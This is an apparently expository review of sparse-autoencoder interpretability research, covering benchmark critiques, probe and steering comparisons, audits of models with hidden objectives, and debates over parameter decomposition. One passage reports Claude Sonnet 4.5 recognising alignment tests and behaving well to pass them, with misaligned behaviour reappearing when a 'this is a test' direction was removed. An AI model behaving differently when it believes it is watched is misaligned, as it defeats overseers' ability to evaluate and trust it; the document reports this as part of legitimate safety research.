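In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent. They found the most common features and missed nearly all the rare ones. The features in both versions were independent, so absorption cannot have caused the failures. TopK did best here but was less consistent between random seeds on GPT-2, so neither result shows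 which design is better on a language model.

In the second part of the study, Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, keeping parts of some autoencoders at or near their random starting values. In the "frozen decoder" version, the decoder directions were random and fixed. In the "frozen encoder" version, the encoder directions were random and fixed, and training could adjust only the latents' thresholds and the decoder. In the "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

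| Test | Fully trained | Best-matching constrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others (RAVEL) | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The close match on RAVEL is especially troubling because RAVEL tests interventions and had held up well in Chanin's audit. Shi and colleagues' six-level scale for claims about features requires an intervention for claims near the top. But RAVEL's procedure learns which of a dictionary's tens of thousands of latents to change. A good score may show that changing some group of latents together produces the edit, without showing that any one of them is a feature of the model.

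Soft-frozen latents could still capture a good deal of real structure. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that start. By comparison, two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The encoder was also free to learn.

The stricter versions did worse on several tests. With a fully frozen decoder, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the RAVEL score to between 0.57 and 0.62. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 per cent of the latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. Full training therefore improves a dictionary, but it barely changes the scores on some standard tests. In detecting concepts, for instance, a BatchTopK dictionary with a fully frozen decoder scored 0.70 at one sparsity level, the same as the trained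 one. With so many latents, some will match a given concept by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders. They propose requiring new designs to beat the constrained versions by a clear margin. They did not run the comparison on transcoders or crosscoders, so it is unknown how far the problem extends to attribution graphs.

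### The error that larger dictionaries leave

Even if every latent were correct, a dictionary would leave part of the activation unexplained. OpenAI's researchers fitted a curve to reconstruction error against dictionary size, and the best fit included a constant error that larger dictionaries would not remove. They suspected that activations contain a component with denser structure, such as noise, that a sparse sum of latents cannot capture.

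In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used linear regression to predict this error vector from the original activation, using public dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The regression explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. Missing features could produce this pattern, because if the dictionary lacks a direction that does not overlap with the others, projecting the activation onto that direction gives exactly the missing part.

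The remainder, called nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers of the two Gemma models as dictionaries grew by several orders of magnitude at a fixed L0. Total error fell only because the linearly predictable part shrank. Larger dictionaries also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

Nonlinear error seems to contain fewer undiscovered features. When Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on each part of the error separately, those trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed it less accurately and had less interpretable latents than those trained on the other part. The language model still uses some of the nonlinear part, because leaving it out raised the model's loss in proportion to the size of that part.

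The claim that nonlinear error never shrinks is extrapolated from existing dictionaries and holds only for a fixed number of active latents (L0). Allowing more active latents reduced the error but made the description of each activation longer. Computing the latent values with a slower, more exact algorithm reduced the error very slightly, so the simple encoder causes only a little of it. Using the outputs of dictionaries from earlier parts of the model helped more. It remains unclear how much of the remaining error is noise and how much comes from features that a sum of one-dimensional latents describes badly, which would still belong in a list of the model's features.

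## Sparse autoencoders tested against simpler methods

When researchers cannot check a dictionary against a model's true features, they can still test whether it helps with a task people care about. This test needs no agreed definition of a feature, but it does need a comparison with the best simple method for the same task. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found few earlier studies of this kind. One had used latents to remove a bias from a classifier, and another had used them to stop a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns). Each positive study examined a single example, and the baselines varied in strength.

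### Linear probes

The simple method in most of these comparisons is the linear probe, a classifier with one weight for each dimension of the activation vector h:

score = w · h + b

To build a probe for harmful requests, researchers record a language model's activations on prompts that people have labelled harmful or harmless. They adjust w and b until harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones. Logistic regression does this by converting the score into a probability and minimising cross-entropy. A simpler method, difference in means, sets w to the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones.

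A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues therefore place this evidence near the bottom of their scale of claims about features.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes a sparse autoencoder as a set of linear probes without known labels. Each latent reads one direction, as a probe does, but it is trained to help reconstruct activations rather than to detect harmful requests. To use a sparse autoencoder for detection, researchers usually pick the k latents whose average activations differ most between the two classes and train a classifier on those k activations alone.

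The dictionary might have an advantage when the training examples are misleading. A probe with thousands of weights can fit any accidental difference between the classes, such as punctuation. A classifier restricted to a few meaningful latents is less able to do this, so it might work better on new kinds of input.

Most of the results below are AUROC scores. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

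### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this idea in a March 2025 update. They reasoned that sparse autoencoders should already make some useful task easier if they were ever going to help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception. The task they chose was detecting harmful intent in user prompts, including prompts with a jailbreak, which is text meant to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. They counted a prompt as harmful whether or not the jailbreak worked.

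The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca. The team added four jailbreaks to harmful prompts and made some harmless prompts look harmful, for instance by asking only how many words a harmful text contained. The final test used different collections of prompts, two new jailbreaks and two new ways of making harmless prompts look harmful, such as a request to repeat the text in capitals. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples of the same kind and 3,850 test examples.

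All the probes used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the shifted data. The best single latent could not separate the training examples properly. A probe using about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on new examples of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the shifted data, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

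The Gemma Scope dictionaries had not been trained on conversations with the model, so the team suspected that the dictionaries lacked latents for this task. Further training on such conversations closed only about half the gap. Training new dictionaries entirely on chat data did about as well.

Another measurement showed that the dictionaries were losing relevant information. The team trained linear probes on the dictionaries' reconstructions of the activations instead of on the latents. With the original Gemma Scope dictionary, this lowered the score by only 0.002 on ordinary test data but by 0.048 on the shifted data. With a dictionary further trained on chat, the score on the shifted data fell by 0.039.

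Smith and colleagues could not tell why the latents did worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, even in a perfect dictionary. The dictionaries may also have lacked some relevant concepts or represented them badly. A dictionary also has latents for accidental cues, so a small set of latents will not necessarily favour the relevant cues.

The latents did help clean the data. One that separated the two collections especially well seemed to respond to question marks, which led the team to realise that only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed this and similar differences before the main comparison. That probably helped the linear probes too, since they might otherwise have relied on the same cues.

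The team decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders lower priority and turn to other subjects, including models trained to deceive and differences between models. It said this experiment alone would not have justified the change. Other groups had reported disappointing results on probing, steering and removing dangerous knowledge from models, and known faults such as absorption added to its doubts. The team still expected dictionaries to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour, and it saw many ways to use linear probes to monitor frontier models with little compute.

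### Scarce, unbalanced, noisy and shifted data

Dictionaries might do better on concepts other than harmful intent. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 classification tasks, such as telling whether a headline was on the front page, whether an athlete plays basketball or whether one sentence follows logically from another. They mainly used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. The probes read the activation at the last token of each text.

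Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a researcher who can choose among several methods. They trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network, kept the one that did best on validation data, and scored it on a separate test set. They then repeated the procedure with sparse autoencoder probes of 16 or 128 latents added to the options, and measured how much the test score changed.

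With plenty of balanced data, the procedure selected a sparse autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected no gain, because a sparse autoencoder loses information and an ordinary probe has enough examples to learn from. They therefore tried harder versions of the tasks, reducing the training data to as few as two examples, varying the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 per cent, and mislabelling up to half the examples.

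None of these changes gave sparse autoencoders a meaningful average advantage. With scarce or unbalanced data, the procedure selected them on up to 40 tasks, but the final scores did not improve. For the noisy labels, Kantamneni and colleagues compared one sparse autoencoder probe with logistic regression, because choosing a method by its validation score is unreliable when the validation labels are wrong.

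They also tested eight tasks on data that differed from the training examples, and logistic regression often generalised better there too. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. A single latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 when the researchers translated them into French. The latent responded to the English phrase but not the French one, so its meaning was clear but narrower than the task needed.

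To test whether accidental cues caused the drop in scores under the shift, the researchers had another language model rank eight latents for each of three tasks by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised scores on the shifted data for two of the tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were small compared with the drop, so irrelevant latents were not its main cause.

Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight sparse autoencoder designs published in 2023 and 2024. Later designs seemed slightly better for probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. Reconstruction had improved over those two years with little visible gain in probing, which agrees with SAEBench's finding that reconstruction is a poor guide to how well an autoencoder works for other uses.

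### Gains that disappeared

In a post about the study, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels write that they wanted sparse autoencoders to outperform simpler methods, and that several early results looked promising until they tried harder to find a good baseline.

One apparent gain from sparse autoencoders came from using the test data to choose the better method. Suppose two methods both have a true score of 0.70, and their measured scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.02. The higher of the two measured scores will average about 0.711, so adding any equally good method seems to help. When Kantamneni and Engels chose between methods on validation data instead, they could not reliably pick the better one on very noisy tasks, and the gain disappeared.

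Another came from using the whole text. Anthropic researchers had reported that sparse autoencoder probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones when each latent was represented by its highest value on any token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their tasks. The share on which the dictionary won rose to 19.6 per cent, from 2.2 per cent when both methods used only the last token. But the ordinary probe was still reading one token. They gave it access to the whole text as well:

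score = Σₜ aₜ(v · xₜ), where the weights aₜ are softmax(q · xₜ)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t. The learned vector q sets the weight of each token, and v scores each token for the concept. When this baseline was included, the dictionary's share of wins fell to 8.7 per cent. Most of its apparent advantage had come from using more of the text.

An ordinary probe can also help find faults in a dataset, without a sparse autoencoder. In a task to distinguish human text from ChatGPT text, a latent that mostly responded to punctuation had an AUROC of 0.82. This led the researchers to notice that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. When they ran their ordinary probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation, so it could have revealed the same problem.

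The dictionary kept more of an advantage on CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, and many of the labels it contradicted looked wrong. In a check of 1,000 sentences, the majority vote of three language models differed from the label 25 per cent of the time. The ordinary probe could also find many of the errors, but the latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences, probably because only the probe had learned from the wrong labels.

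Kantamneni and Engels add that dictionaries made such faults much easier to find, since tools for interpreting latents already existed. An ordinary probe also gives only one direction, so it could miss a fault that is the second or third most important difference between the classes.

### AxBench and steering

Researchers can also use a latent to steer a model, or change what it writes, as Anthropic did with the Golden Gate Bridge. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with asking the model to mention a given concept. It tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The concepts came from published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each one should have had a matching latent.

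For each concept, a language model wrote 72 training texts that expressed it. Another 72 texts did not. The detection test added difficult negative examples, in which a related word appears in a different sense. In the steering test, the model had to answer an ordinary instruction and work in the concept. Most methods added a multiple of one direction to the activations:

h′ = h + αw

A language model gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, 3/(1/a + 1/b + 1/c). Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a zero on any of them gives zero, so an answer that includes the concept but no longer makes sense scores zero. The researchers chose the strength α on half the instructions and measured the result on the other half.

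| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Latent chosen by its published description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

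The last two rows suggest that bad descriptions caused much of the dictionaries' poor detection score. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to choose a latent, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, close to the other methods. But a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so the test was not very demanding.

Choosing a better detector did not improve steering. The mismatch was greater for the linear probe, which was among the best detectors but steered worse than either kind of latent. A direction that reveals a concept may not be good for producing it. Prompting has an advantage in this comparison because developers train these models to follow instructions, but difference in means beat the latents without that advantage.

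Wu and colleagues acknowledge that automatic descriptions tend to focus on individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen tested how much it would help to have better descriptions. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and matched each tag with latents that were active on the tagged posts. For each forum and layer, they kept the 50 best matches that also passed a rough check of the latent's effect on the output. They then chose a separate steering strength for each latent.

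On several forums, the chosen latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though less well than prompting. Leaving out the check on outputs made only a modest difference. The result shows that AxBench underestimated what well-labelled latents can do, but not that dictionaries match LoRA in general, because LoRA was scored on AxBench's own concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen selected concepts for which they had found a good latent. Someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept may not find a good latent for it. Jørgensen and Hansen also describe steering as controlled damage to the model, and see it as more useful for research than for products.

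### What the negative results count against

In the comments on the DeepMind update, Sam Marks of Anthropic objected that the experiment gave little evidence about sparse autoencoders in particular, because even a dictionary that split activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not give better probes. He thought the team had tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. If they don't, he argued, this counts against a use of interpretability, whatever method supplies the concepts. He also argued that a linear probe is not an interpretability method when people use it only as a classifier and never examine its direction.

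One of the DeepMind researchers replied that people need to detect harmful intent, so a method that misses it is less useful, whatever the reason for the miss. He would have been satisfied with a score slightly below the linear probe's, but he thought such a large gap suggested that the dictionaries had not found the right concepts.

Marks's objection applies to probes built from a few latents, but not to those trained on reconstructions. A perfect dictionary would reconstruct the activations exactly, so a linear probe would do equally well on the reconstructions and the original activations. The loss of 0.048 on shifted data therefore comes from a flaw in the dictionary.

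A commenter on Kantamneni and Engels' post similarly questioned their tests because all the tasks used one layer, and the model may represent some concepts at another layer or not at all. In that case, an ordinary probe can combine many weak clues, but a probe limited to a few latents cannot. Someone who replied agreed that testing several layers would be fairer but doubted that it would change much. They also conceded that the results matter little to someone who wants dictionaries only for discovering features.

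Marks proposed a different test, in which people inspect the latents and decide which ones a classifier may use. He and his colleagues had done this with a classifier that guessed professions from biographies and partly relied on gender. They removed the gender-related latents without needing examples labelled by gender. Marks thinks interpretability is most valuable in cases like this, where no available data separate the wanted reasoning from the unwanted. A more serious example would be a model that might be giving either its best answer or the answer it predicts a person would believe.

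The biography experiment is weaker evidence than it first seemed, because deleting gendered words also works well. Marks agrees that this makes the task easier than he had thought, but he does not accept that deleting words would work in harder cases. Another commenter doubted that such cases would arise often if developers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability. The argument depends on these harder cases, and nobody has yet turned one into a convincing test.

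### Known and unknown concepts

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to reconcile the negative results with more encouraging ones. Probing and steering begin with a concept the researcher has already named, and many methods can handle a named concept. A dictionary is useful when researchers don't know which concept they need, because it gives them a long list of candidates to search.

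Their best example is a 2025 method by Movva and others for generating hypotheses from text. Suppose a researcher has thousands of headlines and the number of clicks each received. The method represents every headline as a vector and trains a sparse autoencoder on the vectors. A statistical model then selects the latents that best predict clicks. For each selected latent, a language model compares headlines that activate it with headlines that do not, and writes a hypothesis such as "headlines about protests get more clicks".

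Peng and colleagues report that the sparse autoencoder method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, word counts or direct questions to a language model, and that raters found them more helpful. The comparison included simpler methods, so it is stronger evidence than a list of interesting latents. The same five researchers developed the method and wrote the position paper, so independent comparisons would be useful. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the method to let researchers account for other variables when selecting latents.

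Errors in the dictionary do less harm in this kind of work. A latent that misses half the protest headlines would make a poor detector, but it can still suggest the right hypothesis about protests. The researcher can then test that hypothesis without the latent by having a language model label every headline for that topic.

This success is weak evidence that dictionaries find a language model's own features. The method only needs latents that describe patterns in headlines, and it would work equally well if the model itself used different features. The result therefore supports using sparse autoencoders to analyse data, a more modest purpose than the one Elhage and colleagues had in mind in 2022.

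Enumerative safety requires a complete list of features, which isn't necessary for coming up with a few good hypotheses about headlines. Marks acknowledged that people who valued dictionaries as a step towards enumerative safety had good reason to be disappointed.

### Comparing models and looking for hidden behaviour

The same approach can show how models differ. Peng and colleagues describe a study that used latents to compare the outputs of two OLMo 2 models and found that the larger one was better at archaic spellings such as "wood" for "would". Another study searched the data used to fine-tune models for features of the answers people preferred. It found that people often preferred toxic answers and often rejected answers that emphasised environmental sustainability. Both findings are about text, so others can check them by reading it.

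Comparing a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning is harder than comparing its outputs, because the latents a crosscoder finds in only one of the two models tend to be the hardest to interpret. Comparing outputs avoids this problem but can reveal only differences that appear in the text.

Anthropic's auditing game tested discovery in a setting closer to the safety problem. Researchers gave a language model a hidden objective, and investigators tried to identify it. Sparse autoencoders seemed useful for this, but Marks later reported that semantic search of the training data, which finds passages by meaning instead of exact words, was also a good baseline. He concluded that training data are easier to understand without interpretability than he had realised. An auditor who has the model but not its training data could not run that search.

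*AuditBench* (2026) gives dictionaries to an AI agent that examines models with hidden behaviours. One of the agent's tools shows which latents from Goodfire's dictionary for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B are active when the examined model answers 50 fixed prompts. The tool first takes the 50 most active latents at every token. These are far too many for the agent to read, so a second language model discards latents that concern syntax or other low-level details, and drops tokens whose remaining latents do not form a coherent group.

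This set-up is weaker when the behaviour is new, because Goodfire trained its dictionary on the original Llama model, not on the altered versions that the agent investigates. If further training has given a model a feature that the original lacked, the dictionary may have no latent for it. The feature would then show up only through other latents that happen to respond to it.

### Uses after the DeepMind update

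Google DeepMind continued to work on sparse autoencoders, releasing Gemma Scope 2 nine months after the update. Two of the update's signatories, Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda, also helped write *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which presents a toolkit for analysing text. To compare two collections of documents, the toolkit calculates the share of documents in each that activate a given latent. It keeps up to 200 latents with the largest differences above three percentage points. A latent active in 12 per cent of one collection and 5 per cent of the other, for example, would be a candidate. A language model then turns the selected latents into hypotheses about how the collections differ.

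*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses latents to find linguistic habits that distinguish AI-generated text, and reports that these cues also make strong classifiers. Here a dictionary does help with detection, because it provides the cues to look for. People can then read the cues and judge whether they are fair grounds for calling a text machine-written, which they could not do with a single probe direction.

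## The charge that the toy model misdirected the program

In June 2025, Lee Sharkey, who had helped start the work on sparse autoencoders at Conjecture, argued that this work was in crisis. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, the written version of a talk he gave at Google DeepMind, divides the field's history into two waves. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers could make a contribution just by showing that networks contained structure people could understand. Polysemantic neurons brought that wave to a crisis. Sharkey thinks *Toy Models of Superposition* began to resolve that crisis by studying a possible cause in depth and prompting a search for a practical solution. Sparse autoencoders then became the main tool of the second wave.

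Sharkey lists findings that the second wave has not explained, or has explained only partly, including absorption, latents that split further in larger dictionaries, multidimensional features and the meaningful arrangement of feature directions. He considers the lack of a satisfactory definition of a feature especially serious, and suspects that many of the other problems follow from it. Researchers also have several incompatible accounts of representations that are spread across many layers or attention heads. In his view, the problems became too much to accept after Google DeepMind's experiment on harmful requests.

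Sharkey calls this account vague and subjective, though right in its general direction, and says the second wave still makes real progress, such as attribution graphs. The claim in his title also depends on treating the field as a branch of computational neuroscience, from which it took sparse coding and the idea of distributed representations. He accepts that someone who sees it as a branch of machine learning could fairly call it pre-paradigmatic, Kuhn's word for a field that has no shared framework yet. He also has a stake in the argument, because he and his colleagues are developing a rival method called parameter decomposition, which he says does not yet amount to a third wave.

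In the comments on Sharkey's post, Adam Shai doubted that parameter decomposition was fundamentally different. He replaced "parameter decomposition" with "activation decomposition" in some of Sharkey's paragraphs and got a similar argument for existing methods. He suspected that researchers had used words like "feature" and "representation" too loosely, and he asked what anyone should do differently if Sharkey was right. Sharkey replied that his method resembles the second wave because he designed it to solve that wave's problems. He was not sure that the historical question had practical consequences. Daniel Tan had earlier argued that the field lacks good paradigms, which is compatible with Sharkey's view that researchers can have a dominant framework and be unhappy with it.

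Sharkey does not blame the toy model for the second crisis. But critics of the program object to three ideas that researchers could have taken from the 2022 paper: that features are the basic units of a network, that the sparsest description is the right one, and that the goal is to list everything a model represents.

### Features or computations

In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at Apollo Research, Chughtai and Bushnaq distinguish features of the activations from features of the model. A feature of the activations helps describe the pattern of activity in one layer, while a feature of the model is something the model's computations use. They argue that any method that studies each layer's activations in isolation is likely to find features of the activations.

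Critics give the example of a model that takes two numbers, x and y, and treats them as unrelated, although in the data the points (x, y) always lie on a complicated curve. The model's activations then contain the curve as well, and a sparse autoencoder would learn latents for sections of it, even though nothing in the model depends on it. The same thing could happen on a large scale in language models, because text is full of regularities that they have not learned to use.

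Another example is a layer of ten neurons that approximates x². Each neuron computes a ReLU function of x, and the next layer uses one weighted sum of the ten results. This sum corresponds to a single direction in a ten-dimensional space, and nothing in the activations distinguishes that direction from the others. A commenter who tried the experiment got similar results, but found the right direction by using gradients, which measure how the output changes with each activation. This works because the gradients depend on the next layer's weights.

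Superposition makes the problem harder to notice. Chughtai and Bushnaq imagine 40,000 neurons computing 80,000 such functions, with ten neurons per function, so the average neuron takes part in 20 functions. Each function occupies ten dimensions, but later layers may use only one of them. A dictionary would find many directions in those ten dimensions, and they would look interpretable because they are all active when the function is.

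Several commenters replied that interventions can separate the two kinds of feature. If changing a latent changes the output as expected, the model presumably uses something along that direction. Chughtai and Bushnaq answered that a direction merely similar to a true feature could pass the same test. Another commenter said it would already be a great success to know which human concepts a model represents, even if the dictionary divided them differently from the model. The reply was that the neurons already contain all the information in a layer, with no reconstruction error, but researchers lack the right way to divide it up, which is the whole point of a decomposition. One of the two also conceded that the post contains no conclusive argument, which is why its title includes "may be".

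The evidence partly supports the critics. Autoencoders have used hundreds of latents to represent a direction that barely affected the output, and have found interpretable latents in networks with random weights. But replacing Texas latents with California latents inside Haiku showed that some latents correspond to quantities the model uses. Those latents came from a transcoder rather than an autoencoder. Chughtai and Bushnaq consider transcoders a step in the right direction but expect the basic versions to have similar problems. For example, if a layer only rotates the unused curve, a transcoder would still learn a latent for each section of it.

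In the main toy model of 2022, the features of the data, of the activations and of the model were the same, because the network only had to reproduce the numbers from which the experimenters had built the data. Anyone who learned what a feature is from this example had no reason to ask which of the three they had found.

The idea that features are basic predates the 2022 paper. Olah and colleagues had called them the fundamental units of neural networks in *Zoom In*, and Sharkey traces the idea back to older work on neural networks and the brain. Elhage and colleagues also warned that directions found by dictionary learning would leave a gap between the description and the parts of the network that do the computing. Later researchers often treated the assumption as safer than this warning suggested. In the comments on *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith adds that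 the hypothesis was often left vague, which made it hard to disprove.

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead of the activations. If θ is the list of all the weights in a network, the method looks for components P₁, P₂ and so on, each as long as θ, such that

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Infinitely many sets of components satisfy this equation. Sharkey describes three requirements for choosing among them:

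- Faithfulness: the components add up to the original weights.
- Minimality: on any one input, as few components as possible are enough to reproduce the network's behaviour.
- Simplicity: each component involves as little computational machinery as possible.

Minimality rests on the idea that a network does not need all its stored knowledge for every input. If one component stores the fact that the sky is blue, researchers should be able to delete that component on unrelated inputs without changing the output. Together, the requirements amount to looking for the shortest description of how the network works on its training data. Sharkey calls components that meet these requirements mechanisms, and he defines a feature as a property of the input that activates a mechanism.

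Braun and colleagues, who developed the method, first tested it on the toy model of superposition. A small case shows why this is a natural test. Suppose three features share two dimensions, with directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other and no bias. The matrix W has one column for each feature. P₁ has the first column of W and zeros elsewhere, and P₂ and P₃ do the same for the second and third columns. These three components add up to W, and each contains a single feature's direction.

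If only the first feature is active, with value x₁, the full network outputs x₁ for that feature. For each of the other two it computes −½x₁, which the ReLU turns into zero. Deleting P₂ and P₃ leaves all three outputs unchanged, so one component is enough on this input even though the three directions overlap. Researchers who had moved on from sparse autoencoders were still using the toy model that had inspired that method.

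The method could solve several of the second wave's problems. An autoencoder can always add another specific latent, such as one for "short" that absorbs "starts with S". Components have less freedom because they must add up to the network's existing weights, so Sharkey expects less splitting and absorption. The same method would also cover mechanisms that involve several dimensions or layers. It would also explain how directions are arranged. Days of the week, for example, might form a circle because a later mechanism requires that shape.

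Sharkey stresses that these are solutions in theory, and his readers questioned some of them. He argues that no mechanism can be missing because the components add up to the whole network. One commenter pointed out that researchers could explain many small components but fail to explain a large one, which would be much like having missing features.

Another commenter asked what happens when two unrelated mechanisms both need the same weight at full strength, say at a value of 2. The components' values for that weight have to add up to 2, so they can't each contain the full weight. A third component could hold the shared weight and be active whenever either mechanism is. But the commenter worried that if many mechanisms overlap like this, the only valid decomposition might be a single component that contains the entire network.

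Knowing a model's mechanisms would not be enough to judge whether it is safe. A commenter on Chughtai and Bushnaq's post noted that identical weights could be harmless for one kind of data and dangerous for another. Researchers would still have to look at data and activations to find out what the inputs to each mechanism mean.

The method has also been hard to scale. If each component is as long as the full list of weights, splitting a 70-million-weight model into 1,000 components requires 70 billion numbers. One researcher who had worked on Apollo's weight-partitioning project described its training as painful and very sensitive to the settings. In June 2025, Sharkey said the existing methods were not scalable or robust enough to show that they solve the second wave's problems in practice. By September 2026, Shi and colleagues counted parameter decomposition among the four main families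 of methods for recovering features, alongside probes, dictionaries and transcoder-like replacements.

### Sparsity as the target

Chughtai and Bushnaq make Sharkey's objection to sparsity more precise with an example of feature composition. In their example, a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. A dictionary with one latent for each kind of object needs one active latent per object, while a dictionary with latents for blue, red, square and circle needs two. Training for sparsity would therefore favour the first dictionary, even though the second matches how the model uses these features.

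In other cases, sparsity favours separate latents. Suppose each input has three active features from one group and three from another. Separate latents need six active at a time, while latents for every pair need nine. But a model might still use the pairs because they are more convenient for its later computations. The sparsest description depends on the data and may not be the one the model uses. One commenter argued that researchers could in principle notice from the activations alone that colour and shape vary separately. The reply was that this structure might be present without the model using it.

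The evidence for this objection is strong, since feature absorption appears even without superposition or a shortage of latents. But it does not show that sparsity is useless. Matryoshka autoencoders keep the sparsity requirement and add a second one, while parameter decomposition and weight-sparse transformers rely on a different kind of sparsity. Critics have mostly either changed what has to be sparse or added a constraint that ties the sparse description to the model's computation.

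In the 2022 experiments, sparsity was a property of the data that explained when superposition was worthwhile. Elhage and colleagues did not show that the sparsest description of a network's activations consists of the network's features. That assumption came from dictionary learning, and it worked well on artificial data much like theirs. They had seen correlated features merge into one direction, a warning that a learned direction might not match a single feature. But they tested only features that always or never occurred together, and absorption appears when a specific feature occurs only alongside a more general one. Their claim that features are sparse was reasonable, but researchers in the program inferred more from it than the experiments supported.

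### Whether to list everything

The most influential challenge to the goal of complete understanding was *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, but it announced in the paper that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now chooses a problem that matters for the safety of future AI systems and measures progress on a related task that it can study today. It tries simple methods first and develops complicated ones only if those fail.

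Their main example comes from Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for "this is a test" from the activations, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Nanda and colleagues note that the direction might also contain concepts related to misalignment, which could have caused some of the bad behaviour, but they don't think this happened.

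Nanda and colleagues argue that complete reverse-engineering is far out of reach. Dictionaries leave errors that show no sign of disappearing, and superposition can extend across layers. When researchers disable one part of a model, other parts may compensate, so the experiment underestimates what the first part did. Newer models also produce long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, which makes their algorithms much more complicated than the one behind a single prediction. Nanda and colleagues suspect that networks have some clear structure that explains the main features of their behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules that also matter for performance. Interpretability has succeeded with the clear structure but made little progress on the messy rules.

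They regard their 2024 work as a tactical mistake. They had measured progress by how accurately autoencoders reconstructed activations at a given sparsity, without knowing how low the error needed to be or what reducing it would let them do. The toy model may have made this measure look more meaningful than it was. The toy model's loss compares the output with the true features, so a low loss means the network has recovered them. An autoencoder's loss instead compares the output with the activations, and Conjecture had shown in December 2022 that this loss can be low even when the autoencoder has learned the wrong directions.

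Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the original aim a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compared simple behavioural experiments to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, and a full understanding to using a proper debugger, which can reveal wrong assumptions that a programmer did not know they were making. He also argued that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail on a new kind of model.

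Gao disagrees that this work lacks ways to measure progress. For instance, researchers can replace a model's activations with values predicted from their explanations and check whether the model still performs well. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions, so there is plenty of room to improve. He also points to progress since 2022, when researchers explained a simple behaviour with over two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each and left out the MLP layers. In OpenAI's weight-sparse models, about half a dozen channels and neurons are enough to explain behaviours of similar complexity. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is uneven because OpenAI trained new models to be easy to understand.

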